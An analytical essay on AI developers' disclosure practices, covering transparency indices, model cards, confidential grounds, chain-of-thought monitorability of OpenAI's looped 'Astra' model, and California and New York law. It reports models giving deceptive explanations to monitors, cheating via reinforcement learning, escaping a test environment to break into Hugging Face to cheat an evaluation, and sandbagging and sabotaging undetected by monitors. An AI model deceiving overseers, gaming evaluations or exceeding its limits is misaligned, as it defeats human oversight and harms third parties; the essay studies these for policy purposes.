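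The whole exercise cost less than $3, which makes it attractive for regular monitoring, but Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human raters. When Wan and colleagues ran an AI search agent alongside their own researchers on six companies, the agent found extra information for an average of 13 indicators per company. It also returned material that looked relevant but was not, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. A fully automatic system may well give credit for such irrelevant material.

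Scorers in both projects give credit for the presence of information, but a point on the Index does not always mean that the fact itself is public. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the Index's scoring sheet for that company, gives Anthropic no point on payments for licensed data because the company called this information proprietary. Anthropic would have earned the point by stating that its contracts forbade disclosure, though readers would still have learned nothing about the payments. The rule is defensible because a contractual ban is at least a specific reason for withholding the information.

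Safety frameworks contain promises, so they need a different kind of score. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores depended on how fully and firmly a framework addressed each criterion, so "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

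The standard is deliberately demanding, so a low score does not show that a company is careless. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 54%. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the third-placed framework, that of the Emirati company G42. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

Every company assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it is willing to accept. This helps explain why the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 left readers unsure what biology result would have crossed the threshold, since a card can hardly be precise about a limit that the developer's policy leaves vague.

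| | Wan and colleagues | Mamirov and colleagues (automated scoring) | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they scored | 13 companies, each on its flagship model | Public documentation of 50 models | 12 safety frameworks |
| What earns credit | Specific information on 100 topics | Detailed text, weighted towards safety | Firm, specific commitments |
| Typical result | Average 40.69 out of 100 | Most providers below 60% | Median 18% |
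| Anthropic | 46 | About 80% | 34% |
| xAI | 14 | About 80% | 16% |

(Wan and colleagues also print a score of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta. Only 46 and 31 are consistent with their average.)

xAI is among the most transparent developers in one column and the least transparent in another. Timing explains part of this, because the Index assessed Grok 3 and xAI later published a fuller card for Grok 4.1. The Index also gives a third of its points to data, computing power and similar inputs, about which xAI discloses almost nothing, while the Atlas favours the safety topics that the newer card covers. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but it makes little sense to call xAI "80% transparent" without naming the topics.

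A high score is even weaker evidence that a model is safe. Only 5 of the Index's 100 indicators concern risks and 5 more concern safeguards built into the model, so IBM's score of 95 mostly reflects openness about other things. None of the three projects tests whether the published evidence supports the developer's conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which critiques the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, did test this, with the help of non-public material. METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's argument because Anthropic had disclosed it in detail, which would also have earned the section a good score on a scale that counts disclosure.

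### Late and missing cards

For three releases in 2025, the developer published the model card late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that it used experimental releases to gather feedback before a full launch, that it would document the model when it became generally available, and that it had already run safety tests.

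This argument has some merit, since a card for a model that is still changing can go out of date quickly. But users already had the model. The label "experimental" described Google's plans and did not protect users from bad answers or make it harder for attackers to get useful ones. If Google had finished its safety tests, it could have published a short summary of the results with a warning that they might change.

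Google told Wan and colleagues that it may test a model internally, then with trusted testers outside the company, then release it to a small share of users before expanding by country and language. A model released this way has no single launch day, which makes it harder to judge whether its card was published on time. The developer can also choose which stage requires a card. Only 7 of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed their release stages.

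OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate one. But a model with lower overall ability can still be worse in a particular area or have weaker safeguards. Readers cannot rule that out without a card, and half a page from OpenAI would have answered most of the question. Anthropic later reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 5, but it put the comparison in writing, with evidence.

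xAI's handling of Grok 4 is more troubling. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released the model in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A draft of that framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. xAI published the final version in August without those thresholds. Whatever the reason, someone deciding in July whether to rely on Grok 4 had neither the test results nor a settled standard to compare them with.

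Large developers now usually publish a card on the day they launch a major model, and California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a new frontier model is deployed. For smaller updates, developers often rely on earlier documents, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 and Google DeepMind with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This saves everyone time as long as readers can tell which old results still apply.

Publication on launch day lets most users read the card before they adopt the model, but it is too late for anyone who might want to challenge the release. By the time an outside expert has read a card as long as the one for Mythos Preview, people may have been using the model for a week. A reader who finds a serious mistake can then only ask the developer to correct the card or withdraw the model, and withdrawing a model after launch is far more disruptive than delaying its release would have been.

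### Models that stay inside the company

If a developer publishes cards only for models it releases, outsiders may not learn about its strongest model. Anthropic's August risk report was unusual because it described an unreleased model, called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and its staff were using both models heavily for coding and for longer, largely autonomous tasks.

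Xataka's Spanish article *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* reports that Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before allowing internal use and did not find it worse aligned than Mythos 5, but did not run its full set of tests because it had no plans to release the model. Some of the testing, like the documentation, therefore depended on release plans, so the company knew less about Model 2 than it would have known about a weaker model it planned to release.

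Press accounts differ on why Anthropic did not release Model 2. Xataka writes that the company considered it too powerful for the public. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and does not intend to release. The company's own statement is better evidence of its reasons than a journalist's interpretation, though outsiders cannot confirm it.

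The report came out fairly promptly, 30 days after the period it covered ended on 15 July. But SiliconANGLE says Anthropic publishes such reports every three to six months, so a model that entered wide internal use on 16 July could remain undescribed for four to seven months. Staff had used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before its card appeared. METR's November assessment shortened the wait for information about the models that followed Model 2, but that depended on Anthropic inviting METR.

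Completeness is harder to judge than speed, because a reader cannot see what a report leaves out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who had doubted that such reports would be worth much, came to think otherwise because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. This view still assumes that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

Three months later, on 24 November 2026, Axios published a darker account from employees, based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat and get around restrictions. The other is that the most advanced internal models increasingly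 hide their reasoning and sometimes give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that in some tests, people found the systems difficult or at times impossible to control.

The staff disagreed about what to do. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, some thought only a tightly controlled group should have access to the most powerful systems, while others replied that internal use was itself dangerous. A few wanted the companies to stop training new models.

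The Axios article has many sources, more than two dozen at two rival companies, and the worries about hidden reasoning are consistent with the growing suspicion of being tested that Anthropic documented in Mythos 5.2. However, accounts of the article give no failure rates or test conditions, so nobody outside the companies can tell how often the models deceive their monitors. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Hearing from them would help establish who said what, but the missing numbers are in the companies' test records.

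### Whether release should still be the trigger

Developers have given few public reasons for tying documentation to release, and the best is that documenting every version would be impractical. If Anthropic trains many exploratory versions, it cannot write a long card and bring in outside evaluators for each one, and most of those cards would describe models that nobody uses for long. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation needs dedicated staff and can expose training methods to competitors. Google's argument about experimental models also applies to internal versions, which may change before anyone finishes documenting them.

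Tying documentation to release also helps because outsiders can see a release happen. If a company launches a model without a card, journalists notice within hours, as they did with GPT-4.1. Nobody outside the company would notice if it failed to document a model that only its own engineers could use.

The main argument for publishing earlier is that a model can harm outsiders before its release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Axios linked unreleased models to several serious incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the platform to cheat on an evaluation. The attack did not depend on Hugging Face being a customer, and a model card published on launch day would have come too late to warn it. An earlier document might not have prevented the attack, but it could have given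 outsiders a reason to ask how well OpenAI isolated its tests.

Anthropic's position makes it hard to defend publishing documentation only when a model is released. Its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If both companies become more cautious about releasing models, their strongest models will stay internal for longer and documents written for release will cover less of what they have, leaving the public with little information about the models that most worry the developers.

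Developers also make important decisions earlier than they used to. Business Today reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. The company also decided to let staff use Mythos Preview widely well before it published the model's card. A document published at release comes too late for anyone who wants to question those decisions while they can still be changed.

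Developers could reasonably publish documentation at two points. Users need a full system card when they get access to a model. For everyone else, a developer could publish a page or two when a model enters wide internal use, stating roughly how it compares with the last documented model, which tests the developer skipped and what limits apply to its use. This would answer most of the objection about exploratory versions, since many of them presumably never reach wide use. It would also take little work at a company like Anthropic, which already reviews models at that point and so has most of the information.

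The harder objection is that such a notice would reveal to competitors, and perhaps foreign governments, that a stronger model exists and what it is good at. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by having developers report to the state on internal use. A regulator or an evaluator could receive the sensitive details first, but until the developer published something, the public would know no more than it did about Model 2 before August.

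## What may be kept confidential, and on what grounds

Developers have five grounds for withholding information: trade secrecy, the security of the model and its safeguards, information hazards, the integrity of tests, and obligations to third parties. For example, a developer that hides a stronger internal model from competitors is treating the model's existence as a trade secret. The grounds often overlap, but they protect different people and stop applying at different times.

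### Five grounds for withholding

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The exact mixture of data used to train a model is a clear case, since a rival who had it could skip many expensive experiments. The pace of a company's own research is a borderline case. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on this as commercially sensitive, and competitors might have learned something from it, but it was also the evidence for a conclusion about safety. This ground is easy to abuse because hiding bad news also has commercial value. Outsiders can reasonably accept secrecy about a data mixture that competitors would copy, but they have no reason to accept it about a failed safety test that a company wants to keep from its customers.

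Developers may withhold details on security grounds if those details would help someone steal a model or get past its safeguards. The clearest example is a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to help with something it should refuse) that the developer has not yet fixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, mentions stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints but omits details that would help a thief.

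Attack success rates are harder to classify. An attacker could use them to pick the weakest product, but readers need them to judge whether a safeguard works. OpenAI publishes some from its prompt injection tests, where the share of attempts the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. Nobody could build an attack from those numbers. A developer abuses the security ground if it uses it to hide a missing safeguard. Security is a sensible reason for silence while the gap is open, but not after the developer closes it.

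In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The types he distinguishes include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details; and attention hazards, where pointing to something already known makes people more likely to use it.

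There is a clear case for withholding correct laboratory instructions for making a pathogen, which testers might collect while probing a model. It is less clear whether a developer should say which step of making a weapon the model helps with most, because this would help officials decide what to guard but also show attackers what to ask. The definition of an information hazard is also broad enough to cover almost any honest account of a dangerous capability, and an outsider cannot dispute the label without seeing the material. A developer could at least name the type of hazard, which would give readers a specific claim to dispute.

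Test integrity is one ground for keeping test questions confidential, because published questions can end up in training data, after which a good score may only show that the model has memorized the answers. OpenAI took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra from an attacking model that had not generated any of the training data. Publishing those prompts could make them less reliable for testing the next model. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

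A model's written reasoning is a borderline case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend that developers publish it, because public attention might push them to tidy it up, which would make it poor evidence of what the model is doing. This is a good reason to withhold the raw text from the public, but not from evaluators.

Keeping a test confidential can also hide its flaws. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Outsiders can't catch a mistake like that if only the developer can run the test. Publishing a few sample questions helps, as does publishing the rest once the test is retired.

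A developer has obligations to third parties when information belongs to someone else or when it has promised to keep the information confidential. A customer's private conversation is an obvious example. A contract that prevents a developer from naming a partner is a more doubtful one. The unnamed security firm that Anthropic cited for Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, may or may not have had a good reason to stay anonymous. A developer can abuse this ground by asking its evaluators to sign a confidentiality agreement and then citing the agreement as its reason for not publishing, when the restriction was its own preference. It helps to know who wanted the confidentiality clause and whether the other party would waive it.

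| Ground | Who publication would harm | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The developer | When rivals learn the information or work it out |
| Security | The developer, its users and possible victims of misuse | When the developer fixes the weakness |
| Information hazard | The public | When a good defence exists, which may be never |
| Test integrity | Anyone who relies on later scores | When testers retire the questions |
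| Obligation to a third party | The customer, evaluator or supplier | When that party consents or the agreement expires |

All of these grounds for confidentiality eventually stop applying, except for some information hazards. A developer can therefore usually say what has to happen before it publishes, even if it cannot give a date.

### The argument for withholding

The case for telling nobody outside the company rests on three claims:

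1. Publishing the detail would help an attacker or rival who could not easily get it otherwise.
2. The resulting harm would be greater than what outsiders would gain.
3. No narrower channel, such as a confidential briefing, would give outsiders most of that gain.

If disclosing a detail to a smaller group would work, the developer can still keep it from the public but should disclose it to that group.

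Bostrom notes that people commonly presume in favour of knowledge and sharing it. If that presumption is right, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to withhold information. A developer who withholds it because attackers could use it therefore has to show that publication would make a difference. The added harm is roughly the increase in an attacker's chance of success multiplied by the damage a successful attack would cause. For an attack that could kill a million people, an increase of one in 100,000 means ten expected deaths, which is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of publishing a minor detail. If the same instructions are already in every textbook, the increase may be close to zero, however terrible the attack. Publication could still create an attention hazard, because an attacker may not know which part of a textbook matters until a leading AI company mentions it.

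The case for confidentiality also depends on whether attackers or defenders can make better use of the detail. The maker of a flawed program can repair it, so publishing the flaw after the repair mostly helps people who still need to install the update. The human body can't be repaired in the same way, and a vaccine can take a long time to develop, so publishing a method for making a pathogen may favour attackers for years. Weak safeguards on an AI model fall between these cases, because a company can improve the filter on its own servers within days but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

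Unlike attackers, competitors have many other ways to learn a secret. They hire each other's staff, study each other's products and read the newspapers. If competitors will probably learn something within three months, keeping it from them is a weak reason to withhold it from the public for a year.

Harm and benefit are hard to compare mainly because the developer makes the comparison. It feels its own losses keenly, while outsiders cannot say how much a detail is worth to them before they have seen it. A loss to the company is also not necessarily a loss to the public, though sometimes it is both. If faster development is dangerous, everyone has an interest in withholding details that would speed up other developers, which was part of McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions. But developers worry much less about informing rivals when the news is good. Far more of the companies that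 Wan and colleagues examined published capability tests than risk tests, even though a capability result also shows competitors what is possible.

The weakest claim for confidentiality is usually that no narrower channel of disclosure would work. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired computer security testers. For the most sensitive material, they suggest letting only part of an audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors cannot see directly. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that something like this is workable for a large developer, although a small one might struggle with the cost.

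Sharing documentation with only selected outsiders still has risks. Any of them could leak it, and staff have to feel safe talking to them. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*.

Preventing misuse is a convincing reason to withhold instructions, such as a pathogen protocol or an unfixed jailbreak, since a few bad actors could do great damage with them and most readers would gain nothing. It is seldom a good reason to withhold test scores or the reasoning behind a release decision, because attackers learn little from those and outsiders can hardly judge the model's risk without them.

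### Four ways to withhold

How a developer withholds information affects how much a reader can still work out. Suppose a company finds that its filter misses 4% of harmful requests, mostly ones written in a particular code, and does not want to reveal the code. It has four options.

| Method | What the public might read | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Marked redaction | The filter missed 4% of harmful requests, mostly those [removed for security reasons]. | The filter has a specific weakness of known size, and the company knows its cause |
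| Summary | The filter has some weaknesses, which we are addressing. | Something is wrong, but it could be trivial or serious |
| Disclosure to a trusted body only | A government institute has reviewed our filter tests. | Somebody outside knows the result, which may be good or bad |
| Silence | Nothing | Very little |

Marked redaction is normally best for readers because it shows where the missing text fits into the argument. They can read past a gap in an example, but if the main evidence for the conclusion is missing, they know they are relying on trust. The stated reason for a redaction may be wrong, so it helps if someone with the full text can say whether the cuts were justified, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report.

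Developers should also mark changes they make after publication. OpenAI noted in the Astra card's change log that it had removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded or monitored, and said it did so to reduce confusion. Readers who doubt that reason still know the chart existed and can look for an older copy. In contrast, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in their safety frameworks without clear justification. They note that without change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has revised a commitment sensibly or backed away from it.

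A summary's usefulness can depend almost entirely on whether it includes the important number. The value of disclosure to a trusted body depends on whether that body can disagree in public. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full audit report while the public gets a shortened version. This works if the auditor controls the conclusions of both versions. If the developer can veto the public version, the auditor's silence does not mean it found no problems.

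Readers cannot tell from silence alone whether a developer is hiding a bad result or has a legitimate reason to withhold information. Suppose half of all developers have a bad result to hide and all of them keep quiet. If one in five developers with good results also keeps quiet, for legitimate reasons, then about 83% of the silent developers have something bad to hide. If four in five do so, the figure falls to about 56%, barely above the 50% among all developers. Legitimate secrecy therefore makes bad results easier to hide. A developer with a good reason to withhold something should want to disclose the omission and explain it, because otherwise readers may assume it is hiding a bad result.

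### OpenAI and the design of GPT-6 Astra

One feature of the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was both a trade secret and evidence about safety. Modern reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs that a model is about to do something it should not, and "monitorability" is how well this monitoring works. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that models need a chain of thought because they can only do a limited amount of thinking in a single step, a limit that researchers call depth. A deeper model can work out more before it has to write anything down.

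On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), an ordinary model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through its layers in sequence, while a looped model passes it through the same block of layers several times, and the results between passes never appear as text.

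The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. According to Kahn, Pachocki also promised to share more about the design later.

OpenAI was much more open about the test results than about the design. Its safety overview lists the fact that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol among the most important facts about the launch. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

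The Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports figures from the system card, which drew on more than 13,000 tasks. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra altered it as instructed 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only the commands the model sent to its tools.

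OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its test results on Astra's monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report on monitorability, and that OpenAI did so for its test results. The company also gave reasons not to panic. The worst findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. Astra's written reasoning could still be revealing. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, it often acknowledged the limits of its task there and then went beyond them.

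The overview does not mention the looped design, however, and the system card's section on data and training describes filtered data and reinforcement learning but not the architecture. OpenAI's main reassurance was that it had seen no sign of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text, which suggested that Astra could evade monitoring mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. But how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out depends partly on its depth, so a reader who does not know the depth cannot tell how difficult those tasks might be.

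Pachocki said publicly that Astra's hidden depth was not substantially greater than GPT-4's. The comparison is somewhat useful, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth either.

### How much the design matters

Redwood Research has worked out a way to measure depth as the longest chain of calculations a system can perform without passing through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, the standard design behind language models, the figure is roughly

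L × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, h is the width of the model's internal state, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Running all 60 layers twice doubles this to 10,320, the same as for an ordinary model with 120 layers.

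These figures are moderate. Redwood found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. By comparison, if the 60-layer model could pass its internal state instead of text through 1,000 consecutive steps, its depth would be about 5 million, and monitors would have very little to read.

A few loops therefore need not be alarming. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that reusing layers does not in itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation, as ordinary layers or a larger model would. Redwood is more worried, because the depth of open-source models has barely grown in recent years and even a doubling would equal years of normal scaling. Looped models may also be easier to extend than ordinary ones, since a developer could increase the number of passes without adding layers. Tests at two passes would be weak evidence of how the same model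 behaves at twenty.

It is also unclear how much of Astra's decline came from the design. The ability to control written reasoning had already risen about ninefold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests other causes, unless Sol's design had also changed. In September, Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 paper by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that this is partly true. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling their chain of thought, while better basic text prediction helps them reason without one. But the paper also reports that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research considers the cause of Astra's decline unclear, and thinks the public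 evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

### Competition and the missing detail

OpenAI has a substantial competitive case for secrecy. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power, which is a large advantage when customers are complaining about costs. Rivals could save a lot of time if they knew which layers OpenAI repeats, how many times, and how it keeps training stable.

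The case for confidentiality is much weaker for the mere fact that Astra uses loops. Academic researchers had already published the method. Competitors would still have benefited from learning that it worked in a leading model, but after 1 September they could read that in the press. OpenAI could have confirmed it in the system card two days later with little further benefit to competitors.

OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. Kahn notes that hiding part of a model's reasoning can make it harder to distil, meaning that a rival has more trouble training a smaller model on its outputs. The property that makes Astra harder to monitor may therefore also make it harder to copy. OpenAI wants to prevent such copying, and says in the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, that it has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. The company is therefore poorly placed to weigh the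 two effects alone.

Outsiders cannot hold OpenAI to its promises about monitoring without more detail. At the launch, Pachocki said the company would not accept a loss of monitorability "beyond a certain level" and would stop scaling up until it had regained enough confidence, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. He gave no number for that level in the pledge. A few days later he wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less effective, as Fortune (2026) reported. Nobody outside the company can tell how close that decline is to the level at which OpenAI said it would stop scaling up.

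Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, feared that other companies would take the technique further even if OpenAI did not, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Such a standard would need figures comparable across companies.

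Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) offers a compromise. Companies would publish the approximate depth of their most capable models, including internal ones at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They could state it as a multiple of the depth of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and measure. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the design, by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false claims. Companies would also test whether a model can learn to misbehave without revealing it in writing, show outside experts the unredacted results, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

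Disclosing only a model's depth would provide safety evidence while largely protecting the trade secret. A depth of 10,320 could mean 120 ordinary layers or 60 layers run twice, so a competitor who saw only that number could not copy the design. Redwood admits that its proposal would still reveal some intellectual property. Rivals would learn from a sudden jump in depth, for instance, that a company had adopted some form of recurrence. That seems acceptable because the information bears so directly on whether people can supervise these models, and particularly because the most valuable details would stay secret.

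The depth figure does not capture the effects of training, which OpenAI's November study found to be important, and Redwood acknowledges that its formula overstates the concern for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some looped designs can also pass hidden information from one token to the next through the model's stored memory of earlier text, so limiting the passes per token may not limit the hidden reasoning over a whole answer. An evaluator who relied on interviews might not know to ask about this, so at least one person outside the company should probably see the design itself, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

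OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, though thezvi notes that monitors watching both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. If OpenAI had published each model's depth, outsiders could have started to look for the cause. An unchanged depth would point to training, and the fix might be different rewards or data. An increase would give them reason to ask whether OpenAI had used more looping than in the earlier model.

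## What the law requires to be published, reported or kept confidential

California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but not their models' architecture, so OpenAI did not have to publish how GPT-6 Astra loops through its layers. In the EU, regulators can ask for the architecture but must keep it confidential. Under both legal systems, the public gets a summary once a model reaches customers, and officials get some further information in confidence.

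### What California requires

California's SB 53 was enacted in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can bring an older model over the threshold by training it further. Some duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

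Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller developer's report needs only the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It does not have to include safety tests. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card that contains all the required information counts as the report.

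"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form. A large developer could therefore meet its duties without publishing anything about child safety or bad medical advice, which probably matter more to most users.

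Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover capability thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. Developers must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This partly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. But developers also use the framework to set out how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so that decision is largely left to them.

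A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The law does not require a separate notice when the developer's staff start using a new model, so officials would learn about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 only if the developer had assessed its risks and mentioned it in the summary.

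A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so any duty to report it under these rules would probably have depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI, their developer.

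Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to them. The law also protects safety staff who report violations to the authorities.

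### What a developer may redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact a document it has to publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years.

In the earlier example, the filter misses requests written in a particular code. The label "removed for security reasons" gives a reason for the removal but hardly describes what was removed. "Name of a code that gets past the filter, removed until we fix it" would do both, and an attacker would learn little from it.

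The law does not list test integrity or obligations to third parties as grounds for redaction, though both are common reasons for secrecy. A developer that has promised a partner confidentiality cannot redact the partner's name for that reason alone. It would have to show, for instance, that the name was its own trade secret or that publishing it would endanger the public. Redacting test questions is easier to justify, because a collection of good questions can be a trade secret and some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves.

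The bigger weakness is that the law requires only summaries and does not say how detailed they must be. Leaving a fact out of a summary is not a redaction, so the developer does not have to mark the omission. A developer could write a single sentence about its biology tests and avoid the redaction rules almost entirely.

The main limit on such omissions is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban applies beyond transparency reports, so it should also cover blog posts and interviews. A vague summary that concealed a bad result might well violate it, though the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. To prove a violation, the Attorney General would usually need the unredacted text and the test results, and might have to sue to get them.

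### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses almost the same wording as California's SB 53 for transparency reports and redactions, so a developer could probably publish one document for both states.

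New York is stricter about incidents, giving a developer 72 hours to report one after it determines, or knows enough to reasonably believe, that the incident has occurred. A developer also needs the state's agreement to submit confidential summaries on a schedule other than every three months, whereas California lets it choose any reasonable schedule. Penalties in New York rise to as much as $3 million for violations after the first.

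New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules. The office can consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident, if it finds that they would improve safety and transparency. This power could eventually matter more than the other differences, because the office could ask for details that a developer now leaves out of its summaries.

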